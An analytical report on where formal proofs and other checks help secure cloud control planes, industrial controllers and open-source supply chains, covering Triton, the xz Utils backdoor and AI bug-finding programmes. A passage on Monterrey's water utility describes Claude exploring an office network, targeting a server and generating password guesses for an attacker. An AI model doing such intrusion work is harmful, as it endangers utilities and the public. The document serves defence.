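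Specification, proofs and code together took only a third of the effort. The translator took another third, and testing took the rest. Most code changes broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days until the team restructured the most fragile proofs.

An authorisation engine takes the caller's identity as given. If an attacker forges a token identifying them as the commerce secretary, even a perfect engine will let them read the secretary's mail. Such an engine could not have stopped Storm-0558 or an attack through the Entra ID flaw.

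### Finding logic bugs with AI

In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well language models find logic bugs, the kind behind most authorisation failures. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the design. The researchers took 21 known bugs from the database SQLite, an image library and two compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if an input gave different results in the patched and unpatched versions. The researchers told the model which rule the code should follow in informed runs, but it had to work out the rule itself in blind runs.

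| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found informed, of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with AI | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI | 0 | 1 |

In the informed symbolic-execution runs, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two. Newer models do much better at blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

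Stating the rule nearly doubled the score for code review and more than doubled it for informal proofs. A provider that gives an AI reviewer a written rule, such as "the token's tenant must match the data's tenant", may therefore get much of the benefit before anyone writes a formal proof. But none of the 21 bugs was in authorisation code, and because so many attempts were allowed, the scores don't show how many false alarms a reviewer would have to sort through. In separate work, the researchers found new bugs in two systems that, like an authorisation engine, decide what to allow: the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether a program is safe to run inside the kernel, and Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-centre chips.

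### Who gets to choose

Only the provider can see a control plane's code, so nobody else can verify it. Outsiders also lack a reliable list of past flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers don't always register or disclose a flaw when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft did issue a CVE number for the Entra ID flaw, seven weeks after fixing it, and told customers they needed to do nothing. SecurityWeek objected that this hid how serious the flaw had been. AWS promises a public account of any outage with broad and significant customer impact, but that promise doesn't cover a flaw that nobody exploited.

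Disclosure works better when an outside body can demand it. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that its account of the crash dump was wrong, and corrected it in March 2024 after the board asked repeatedly. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. In the European Union, financial supervisors can inspect cloud providers they have designated as critical to banks and insurers, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, so they could ask what those companies have proved about their token checks.

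A large customer can put similar questions into a contract. It could ask which old interfaces and token types still work and when the provider will retire them, how old the signing keys are, and which release of the code each proof covers. It should also insist on access logs. The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion only because it had paid extra for a log of who opened its mail.

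### What to verify first in a control plane

The order below puts flaws that cross every tenant first, and among those, the ones that take the least work to remove.

| Target | What to do | Reason for its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old interfaces and token types | Remove them, or put them behind the same checks as new ones | It needs no proof, and would have closed the Entra ID flaw. |
| Token validation | Make every service use one library, and prove that it returns an identity only if the key, tenant and expiry date are all correct | The code is small, and one omission can expose everybody. |
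| Signing keys | Keep them in hardware that never releases them, and replace them automatically | A stolen key defeats a correct validator. |
| Authorisation engine | Prove that it follows its specification, and compare it with the old engine on real requests | A mistake can affect every service, but the work may take years. |
| Automation that changes shared records | Check the design with TLA+, and make each write fail if a newer one exists | A race can stop a whole region, though engineers can repair the damage. |
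| Recovery after an outage | Prove that controllers eventually catch up, and test them under heavy load | It shortens outages but doesn't prevent them. |

A shared library for validating tokens matters because each separate implementation is another chance for a mistake. If 200 services each wrote their own validation code, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of omitting a check, the chance of at least one gap would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The library should return an identity only after making every check, so that a developer can't forget one. A flaw in the library would affect all 200 services, which is a good reason to prove it correct.

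The hypervisor, discussed earlier, also belongs near the top of the list of software to verify. Customers can start by checking their own policies, since tools such as Access Analyzer don't require access to the provider's code.

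## Industrial controllers and safety systems

The owner of a factory or waterworks usually has the program that runs its machinery and so can verify it, whereas only the provider can verify a cloud control plane. The program runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC) and is often short enough to check completely.

### The scan cycle and the safety controller

A PLC reads all its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom, and then sets its outputs. Each round is called a scan, or cycle, and typically takes a fraction of a second. The program can store values from one cycle to the next, so its response may depend on something that happened hours earlier. Engineers write these programs as diagrams or in Structured Text, a language that looks like ordinary code.

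Dangerous plants also have a separate safety controller. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* explains that this controller monitors whether the process stays within its limits. If it doesn't, the controller raises an alarm and returns the plant to a safe state or shuts it down. The safety controller has traditionally run independently of the other equipment so that it keeps working when the main controller has a fault.

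Control logic is well suited to formal proof because each cycle has a clear end at which a checker can test a property, and because engineers have usually already listed the hazards. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, recommends formal methods for some stages of development, depending on how critical the component is.

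### A pump that runs dry

Suppose a pump draws water from a tank and burns out if it runs dry. Its program has four inputs: a start button, a stop button, a low-water sensor, and a reset button that clears the low-water trip.

```
IF start AND NOT low THEN run := TRUE; END_IF;
IF stop THEN run := FALSE; END_IF;
IF low THEN trip := TRUE; END_IF;
IF reset THEN trip := FALSE; END_IF;
pump := run AND NOT trip;
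```

The safety property is that if the water is low at the end of a cycle, the pump is off at the end of the same cycle. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this is

G (low → ¬pump)

where G means "at the end of every cycle", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

A model checker starts with both stored values, run and trip, set to false. It tries all 16 combinations of the four inputs, and none breaks the property. It then tries all 16 again from each pair of stored values that the first cycle could have produced, and finds this sequence, in which nobody presses stop:

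| Cycle | start | low | reset | run | trip | pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | on | off | off | true | false | on |
| 2 | off | on | on | true | true, then false | on |

In the second cycle, the third line sets the trip and the fourth clears it before the last line reads it. If the reset button sticks, the pump keeps running in an empty tank. An engineer who tested the program by letting the tank run low, watching the pump stop, refilling the tank and pressing reset would not have found this fault.

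Swapping the third and fourth lines fixes the program, because low water then always leaves the trip set when the last line runs. Two stored bits and four inputs make only 64 cases, so the checker can cover every possible cycle. But a program that never started the pump would also satisfy the property. The specification needs a second one, which requires the pump to run when somebody presses start and nothing forbids it:

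G (start ∧ ¬stop ∧ ¬low ∧ ¬trip → pump)

Numbers and timers make real programs harder to check. Two 16-bit sensor readings alone have more than four billion combinations.

### What CERN has checked

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a tool called PLCverif to do this for its own controllers and made it open source in 2020. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes the method. An engineer picks a sentence template and fills it in with variables from the program. One of the templates has the same form as the pump's safety property. The tool translates the sentence into temporal logic and the program into a mathematical model, removes the parts that can't affect the result, and runs an existing model checker. If the property fails, the engineer gets the sequence of inputs that caused the failure and can replay it on a real controller.

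One of the systems CERN checked keeps people away from the beam of the Super Proton Synchrotron, a large accelerator. Sixteen controllers, one for each access zone, run the same program every 300 milliseconds with different settings for doors and emergency handles. The design document has 106 formulas for 29 program modules. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, report results for two of the modules:

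- The first decides whether a group of doors is safe. It has about 700 lines and some 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations of inputs and settings. PLCverif confirmed the property for all 16 groups in 41 seconds.
- The second controls the switch between beam and access modes, in about 1,200 lines. One check failed after 93 seconds because the documentation had left a variable out of a formula. Another failed after 147 seconds because the program itself had left variables out of the conditions for releasing an access key. CERN corrected the program before the system went into service.

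Other modules had too many inputs and settings for the tool to finish.

CERN later verified a complete access system for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another checked it. Across CERN's projects, the most common cause of a discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, not a faulty program. Often, as in the pump program, one rule switched an output on, another switched it off, and nobody had written down which should take priority.

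The GSI program also used ready-made Siemens functions whose code the manufacturer hides. The team wrote its own versions and compared them with the originals in simulation, using six sequences of 25 cycles each for one function. The proof assumes these substitutes behave like the originals, so an untested difference could make a valid proof misleading. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which proposes a successor to PLCverif, reports that the older tool is tied to Siemens formats and that its main checker covers only a limited number of steps.

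### Control programs written by AI

Language models can now write Structured Text from plain-language descriptions. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. On the first attempt, 85% of the programs compiled, but only 75% matched the reference on every scan. GPT-5.5 did best, with 84%. Newer models would probably score higher.

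The models succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but on only 49% of those with more than 80. Of the 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, 98 had the right outputs again by the last scan, so a test that checked only the final outputs would have passed them. Even a brief error can do damage, for example by opening a valve for two scans when it should stay shut.

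Chen and colleagues raised the average to 83% by having each model write five programs, repair those that did not compile, and pick one using tests it had written beforehand. Other systems, including LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, feed a model checker's results back to the language model. The study left out that step because the published versions lacked suitable properties for the tasks, so its 76% for Agents4PLC doesn't measure how much formal checking helps.

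*SemaPLC* (2026) describes a system that withholds code until it passes a series of checks. When Chen and colleagues reconstructed the system with the older GPT-4o, it approved 75 programs, of which 69 were correct, and rejected 42 other correct ones. For a pump, rejecting correct programs is acceptable, but an 8% error rate among the approved ones is still too high. An engineer should state the safety property separately and have a model checker test the AI's program against it.

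### Attacks on the controller itself

In June and August 2017, malware called Triton attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI says the US government attributes it to a Russian state research institute. CISA's *HatMan* (2017), named after another term for the malware, explains that it altered the firmware in the controller's memory. The attackers could then send special packets to read or change the memory and run their own code. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, Triton also added its code to the list of programs the firmware runs once each cycle.

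The plant could have prevented the Triton attack by not leaving the controller's physical key in the "program" position. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* notes that this type of controller accepts new programs only when the key is in that position.

A proof of the plant's shutdown logic would have remained valid throughout the attack, but it would have assumed that the controller ran the proven program on unaltered firmware and that nothing else could change the outputs. Triton's changes could have had the same effect on the pump as a sixth line reading `pump := TRUE`.

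Attackers can disable a controller's protections by changing its program, without touching the firmware. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with six other agencies, describes intruders who connected to exposed controllers with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the project files, which contain the control programs, and modified or deleted parts of the logic. Some of the changes disabled shutdowns and alarms. At one site, the new file kept the original logic but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits.

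A cruder wave of attacks hit American water utilities in July. The intruders locked operators out of controllers by changing passwords and network addresses. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA reported boil-water notices. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* says many of the controllers were connected to the internet through cellular modems, often with default or weak passwords.

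The table shows where a proof of the control logic helps.

| Event | Does the proof help? | What else the plant needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody holds reset while the tank runs low | Yes | A working sensor |
| An intruder sends a dangerous command from an operator's screen | Yes, if the proven interlock blocks it | Strong logins, to limit other harm |
| An intruder fakes the sensor reading | No | A second, independent sensor |
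| An intruder loads an altered program | Only if somebody rechecks the program that is running | The key in the "run" position, and a login for programming |
| An intruder alters the firmware | No | Firmware that rejects unsigned changes, ideally with verified code for handling packets |
| An intruder changes the password or address | No | No connection to the internet, and a way to run the equipment by hand |

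Proofs therefore prevent accidents and some manipulation. The second row matters most for security, because an intruder who controls only the supervisory software can't make a proven interlock start the pump in an empty tank.

Rechecking can also expose tampering. Overriding the limits at the American site would have violated a property that required them. A plant with a trusted copy of the program can find such changes more easily by comparing files, so rechecking helps most when no trusted copy exists, for instance when a contractor supplied the program. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses formal verification to detect malicious code that waits for a trigger and to identify that trigger. None of these methods is reliable if altered firmware can hide the running program.

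### The attempt on Monterrey's water system

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT for analysing stolen data. The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly attack scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives this account:

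1. The attacker told Claude to explore the office network. As WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) notes, the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment.
2. Claude found a server that passes data between the office and the control systems, and singled it out as a valuable target.
3. It noticed that a single password protected the server's web page, read the supplier's manuals, and drew up a list of default passwords and others based on the utility.
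4. It tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

A proof of the pump logic would not have affected any of these steps. A good password stopped the attack, so logins and the boundary between the office and control networks should be verified first.

The attacker in this case showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied it within hours. The estimated chance of attack should therefore be higher for plants that were safe mainly because few criminals understood them. Dragos found no new industrial attack techniques, but its evidence dates from last winter. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help develop attacks on PLCs that water utilities use.

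An example with invented numbers shows how much the two jobs can differ in the losses they prevent per person-month. Suppose a utility has a 20% chance over five years of an attack that costs $10 million. Taking its controllers off the internet and changing their passwords takes half a person-month and removes 80% of that risk, which prevents $3.2 million in expected losses per person-month. Proving the pump and dosing interlocks takes two person-months and removes 10% of the remaining attack risk, which prevents $40,000 in expected losses. If faulty logic also has a 3% chance of causing a $10 million accident, and the proof removes 80% of that risk, it prevents another $240,000. The proof then prevents $140,000 per person-month, and six-sevenths of that comes from accidents, so a team that ranked control logic by attacks alone would undervalue it.

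### Choosing plants and functions

These questions help decide where to prove control logic:

1. Has the plant done the basic work? Its controllers should be off the internet, with new passwords and their keys in the "run" position. Otherwise, start there.
2. Could the function hurt people before anyone can step in? In the July attacks, the damage depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. A mechanical relief valve also lowers the priority.
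3. Can the engineers state the hazard in terms of inputs and outputs, and agree which rule wins when two conflict?
4. Is the logic mostly on-off values, in a language that a checker supports, with few hidden functions?
5. Do many sites run the same program? CERN could cover 16 zones with one proof by allowing every possible setting. A contractor that installs the same pump logic for dozens of small utilities could do likewise.
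6. Will somebody rerun the check after every change and confirm that the controller still has the proven version?

The emergency shutdown functions of chemical plants are the best candidates for verification, followed by the dosing limits of large water utilities. A small utility whose staff can run the pumps by hand should buy a firewall before paying for verification.

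## The xz Utils backdoor and what proofs of code leave out

A proof about pump logic is useful only if the controller runs the program that the engineers proved. In open-source software, too, the program that runs can differ from the one that was checked. In 2024 an attacker used this gap to plant a backdoor (a deliberately hidden way in) in xz Utils, a compression tool found on nearly every Linux system.

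### How the attacker became a maintainer

Lasse Collin started xz in 2005 and maintained it without pay. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Useful patches followed. Jia Tan eventually wrote over 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

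From April 2022, posters using other names complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that xz was "an unpaid hobby project" and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The posters' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker had probably invented these identities. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

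The attacker then spent months preparing, and each change had an innocent explanation. Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports about xz from Google's fuzzing service. Another unknown contributor added a feature that runs some of the library's code while a program is still loading it, and Jia Tan switched that feature off in the fuzzing builds.

In February 2024, Jia Tan added the malicious code, disguised as compressed test files, to the public repository. Compression libraries often include such files, and reviewers can't read them. Nothing in the repository activated the code, but the packaged release that Linux distributions built from contained an altered build script that extracted the code and inserted it into the library.

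The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, which starts a machine's services. The modified OpenSSH loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded xz's library. When the OpenSSH server started, the backdoor replaced the function that checks login keys. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

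Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. A rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, he reported on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The backdoored versions of xz Utils had reached few systems other than pre-release ones, such as Debian's testing branch and the Fedora 40 beta. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-3094* gives the backdoor the maximum severity score of 10 but lists no Ubuntu release as affected. Nobody has identified the attacker, according to *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026).

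Cox estimates in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that two years of a competent engineer's time cost the attacker less than a million dollars and the malicious code perhaps another million. By his estimate, the access the attack nearly gained could have been worth billions. AI may sharply reduce the cost of the engineer's time, because one attacker could use agents to send helpful patches to many tired maintainers at once.

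### Whether a ranking would have found xz

The first open-source census's public spreadsheet lists xz on row 254 of 428, with a risk index of 6 out of 13, according to *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026). The index gave xz no points for thin staffing because its data listed five contributors in the past year, although one person was doing most of the work. If the data had listed one contributor, the index would have been 10. The formula also lowers a project's risk index by four points when the number of contributors rises from three to four, even if the fourth is an attacker.

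Wheeler and Khakimov did better when they reviewed the packages by hand and rated xz as vital. But they were thinking of an accidental flaw, and in their notes they counted xz's fairly active mailing list in its favour.

OpenSSF's criticality score rises with activity, so the attacker's work would have raised xz's score, but only slightly. If Jia Tan's arrival took xz from one contributor to two and from one code change a week to ten, the score would have risen by 0.04. Another OpenSSF tool, Scorecard, checks a project's security practices and came closer to detecting the problem. *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz* (2024) reports that Scorecard gave xz zero for code review because 29 of 30 sets of changes had no reviewer. That result would have been a fair warning, but it would hardly have distinguished xz from other projects with one active maintainer, which usually have nobody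 else to review changes.

Reachability analysis would have ranked xz fairly high as a decoder, because it unpacks untrusted files and nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). But it would have missed the route into remote login. OpenSSH never calls xz to decompress anything, so a call graph that starts from OpenSSH's network input has no path to xz. The malicious code only had to be loaded into the same process. A list of the libraries loaded into each privileged process would have shown the connection, which systemd's developers were already removing. They merged that change on 5 March 2024, before the backdoor was discovered, and Cox thinks the plan may have made the attacker hurry.

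Attack records would not have helped, because the census had found only one past vulnerability in xz and the backdoor had no CVE number until Freund reported it. Cox points out that the first major attack of this kind is unlikely to have been found by chance within weeks, so earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. A low count of known takeovers is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

An analyst who combined all this evidence might well have ranked xz near the top, but the reason would have been its decoder. The obvious response would have been to prove the decoder memory-safe.

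### What each kind of proof would have caught

If a team had proved the public source memory-safe in 2023 and kept the proof up to date, the proof would have stayed true throughout the attack. It would have covered the library's C functions, but the malicious code was in test files, which are data, and the script that activated it was only in the release. Users would therefore have been running a different program from the one the team had verified.

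A proof that the shipped program never crashes would probably have succeeded too. Proofs like those Anthropic and Theorem produced for old C libraries are about a test harness, and the backdoor checked that it was running inside the OpenSSH server before it did anything harmful. In a harness it would have stayed idle, and the program would have exited normally. A team that compiled for RISC-V, as Anthropic and Theorem did, wouldn't have had the backdoor in its program at all, because the altered script installed it only on 64-bit x86 Linux. The attacker's first version did cause memory errors and crashes in some configurations. A proof that covered loading in one of these might have failed, but Jia Tan soon released a second version to fix the errors.

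A full functional proof of the shipped library could have exposed the backdoor. Its specification would have to state everything the library may do, whichever program loads it:

- Loading the library changes no memory that belongs to the program or to other libraries, apart from what the system's loader normally sets up.
- Decompressing a file returns the correct data or an error, and changes nothing else.

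The backdoor broke the first rule when it replaced OpenSSH's key check, so no valid proof could exist for that file. The specification has to cover loading, which a proof about decompression alone would leave out. Another option is to prove a rule about the login server together with every library it loads:

remote command runs ⇒ caller passed the login check

This rule doesn't mention compression, but the proof would still have to show that no loaded library interferes with the check.

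Even a full proof is worth little if the attacker controls how people use it. Jia Tan could have published a genuine proof about a clean library and shipped the other one, or weakened the specification until the backdoor satisfied it. Somebody outside the project therefore has to approve the specification and confirm that

shipped file = independently rebuilt file = file in the proof

The first of these two comparisons would have caught the xz backdoor without any proof, if somebody had made it under the right conditions.

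### Reproducible builds and signed provenance

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source under the same conditions gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then rebuild a program from the public source and compare the result with what the project or distribution ships.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) compares two builds of xz 5.6.1, one from the attacker's release file and one from the archive that GitHub generates from the public source. The two libraries were identical, because the altered script installed the backdoor only when it detected a Debian or RPM package build, and NixOS uses neither. When Malka set the variable that marks an RPM build, the libraries were 258 and 210 kilobytes. The comparison therefore has to run in the environment where the distribution builds its packages.

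Comparing the release file directly with the public source turns up mostly harmless differences, because honest maintainers often add generated manuals and set-up scripts to a release. The PostgreSQL database project solves this by making the packaging step reproducible.

Many programs need work before anyone can compare their builds, because a build may record the date or the machine's name. Malka checked the basic build tools in 17 versions of NixOS's package collection from 2017 to 2023. Xz was reproducible in all 17, but 12 had one or two other packages that were not.

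An attacker can also get past a rebuild. If Jia Tan had put the altered script in the public repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor. Anyone could then have read the script, but that helps only if someone does. A compromised compiler could also insert the same backdoor into both builds. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, demonstrated such a compiler in the 1970s with 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

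Signed provenance is a tamper-evident record of the source and build process that produced a file, and of who ran the process. An ordinary signature shows only who signed a file, and Jia Tan, a maintainer, signed the malicious releases with a valid key. If distributions had accepted only releases that an automated service built from the public source, they would have rejected the altered file. The attacker would then have had to change the public source or take over the build service.

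### Attackers who skip the two years

Later attackers have mostly stolen a maintainer's access instead of earning it. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. It began in the automated release process of keyv, a storage library with 154 million downloads a week, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). The attackers published the malicious version through npm's "Trusted Publishers" feature, which accepts releases from a project's own build service, so a record of the release's origin would have shown the correct project and service.

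The ChainDrop worm searched each machine that installed an infected package for publishing credentials, then used them to infect more packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, which together had over two billion monthly installs. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count from the security firm Aikido. ChainDrop is a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in 2025. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same cycle of theft and republication in several other campaigns this year.

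The autumn's cases show that attackers can get malicious code into software in many ways. A master key for LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, leaked and nobody revoked it. Attackers used it to steal GitHub credentials and publish a malicious Python package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). In November, attackers abused the release process of Ethersphere, a cryptocurrency project, to ship software that steals wallet keys, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

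The October attack on a command-line tool from the cloud company OVHcloud is closest to xz in method. The attacker used a developer's hijacked account to replace the released programs (Kovacs (2026), *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*). If the public source was clean, an independent rebuild would have exposed the swap. Users can't run that check on proprietary software such as AOMEI Backupper, which attackers tampered with several times for short periods (Arghire (2026), *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign*).

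Owners have to guard against both stolen credentials and attackers who become trusted maintainers. Stealing credentials is faster but easier to detect, and defenders can revoke the credentials. A maintainer who has earned trust can explain away warnings, as Jia Tan did when testers reported memory errors.

### Money for thin projects

Schneier's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) calls Collin "a national security single point of failure". Cox argues that a relatively small investment in xz could have prevented the attack, and that the same was true of OpenSSL and Heartbleed. Researchers estimated that an audit costing about $100,000 would have found Heartbleed, at a time when OpenSSL received $2,000 a year in donations.

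Two libraries from the first census show the effect of funding. Expat, on the first row, received money because of the census and now has active maintainers. It still had the buffer overflow that Claude found in October, so paid maintenance doesn't replace proof. Libxml2, on row 148, didn't get the help it needed. Its only maintainer announced that security reports would no longer be handled confidentially, because the unpaid work had become a part-time job, and then stepped down in 2025. Mastronardi finds the same imbalance across open source, where companies pay for large projects such as the Linux kernel but leave out many small ones that much other software depends on.

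A paid second maintainer also makes the first harder to pressure. Attackers keep looking for maintainers they can pressure. Soon after the xz attack, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned of a similar takeover attempt that had failed.

### What to check before paying for proofs

An example with invented numbers shows why these checks should come first. Suppose a compression library's expected losses over five years are $20 million from memory errors and $10 million from malicious releases. A proof of memory safety takes 40 person-months and prevents 80% of the losses from memory errors, or $0.4 million per person-month. Independent rebuilds take three person-months to set up and prevent half of the losses from malicious releases, or about $1.7 million per person-month. The rebuilds also let users confirm that they are running the version covered by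 the proof.

1. Find out who can publish a release, who reviews that person's changes and whether anyone pays them. Count the people who do the work, since a list of contributors can hide a project with one exhausted maintainer.
2. If the project is thin, pay for maintenance before adding proofs that somebody will have to repair. Offer the current maintainer money or a colleague with a known employer, and recheck the project whenever control changes hands.
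3. Rebuild the shipped file from the public source in the distribution's own build environment, and investigate any difference.
4. List the libraries loaded into each privileged process, and remove those it doesn't need. Debian's login server did not need a compression library.
5. Limit which accounts and build services can publish, use short-lived credentials, and require a second person to approve each release.
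6. Then commission the proof, and tie it to the rebuilt file.

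## Programmes to harden critical code with AI

The owner of one product can check who maintains its libraries and rebuild their releases. Several companies, governments and foundations are now trying to protect thousands of libraries at once. Most of their programmes use AI to find individual flaws, then ask maintainers to fix them. A few try to remove a whole class of flaw, such as memory errors, by rewriting the code or proving it correct.

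### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) proposes a non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source C and C++ into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. The non-profit would choose libraries by their popularity, state of maintenance, importance for security and difficulty of translation. An ideal candidate is a key dependency of widely used software, with few maintainers and enough tests to show whether the translation works. Parsers, network protocols and system utilities would come first.

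Neglected libraries often lack good tests, so applying these criteria strictly would exclude some of the code that most needs hardening. This is less of a problem than it was in 2025, because AI can now write many of the missing tests for a few dollars per library.

The budget allows $5 million for AI services, or five cents per line. Intel's translation tool cost about two cents per line on its libgit2 program, so the AI budget looks sufficient. Reviewers' time is much scarcer. Fifteen Rust engineers working 1,600 hours a year for five years would have to approve more than 800 lines an hour, four times the reading speed assumed earlier for Signal's specifications, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

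Bradley and Sastry estimate that the work would save $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. The average saving per flaw of any kind is then

0.7 × (0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000) = $18,900

The expected number of flaws isn't stated, but saving $2 billion would require about 106,000, or one for every 950 lines. This flaw rate is the weakest assumption. At one flaw per 10,000 lines, the saving falls to about $200 million, and if only half of users switch to the Rust versions, the project roughly breaks even.

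The exploitation rate looks reasonable, since attackers have so far used two of the 442 CVEs (0.45%) that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The cost per exploited flaw is probably too low for shared libraries, where one flaw can cause thousands of incidents. Bradley and Sastry themselves put the cost of Heartbleed at $500 million or more, a quarter of the estimated saving.

The document describes an organisation that did not exist at the time of writing, so it gives targets and a budget but no results. The best evidence about its central idea comes from other sources.

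### DARPA's contests and free proofs

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which funded Intel's tool, develops methods for translating C into Rust. It is a research programme, so persuading maintainers to adopt the results is outside its remit. Bradley and Sastry would hire five people to do it.

DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. These results showed early on that AI could fix flaws as well as report them, though patches for the planted flaws did not need a maintainer's approval.

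Open-source projects can also get some verification for free, as 123 C libraries did from Anthropic and Theorem in October, but the projects have to maintain the proofs themselves.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find serious flaws before attackers had equally capable models. It gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible threshold for potential harm, but partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements, which a volunteer with one small library may find difficult.

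Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May its models had reported 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table tracks those 6,202 candidates through the later stages. It also gives the latest totals for flaws of every severity, from the public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Serious flaws, 22 May | All flaws, 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
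| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

The two columns cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show a trend. As of November, 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, some because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some confirmed flaws were still unreported because Anthropic and the security firms it hires lacked the capacity to report them.

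VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a failure. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. Known duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same period. The longer a finding is left waiting, the more likely somebody else is to report it first.

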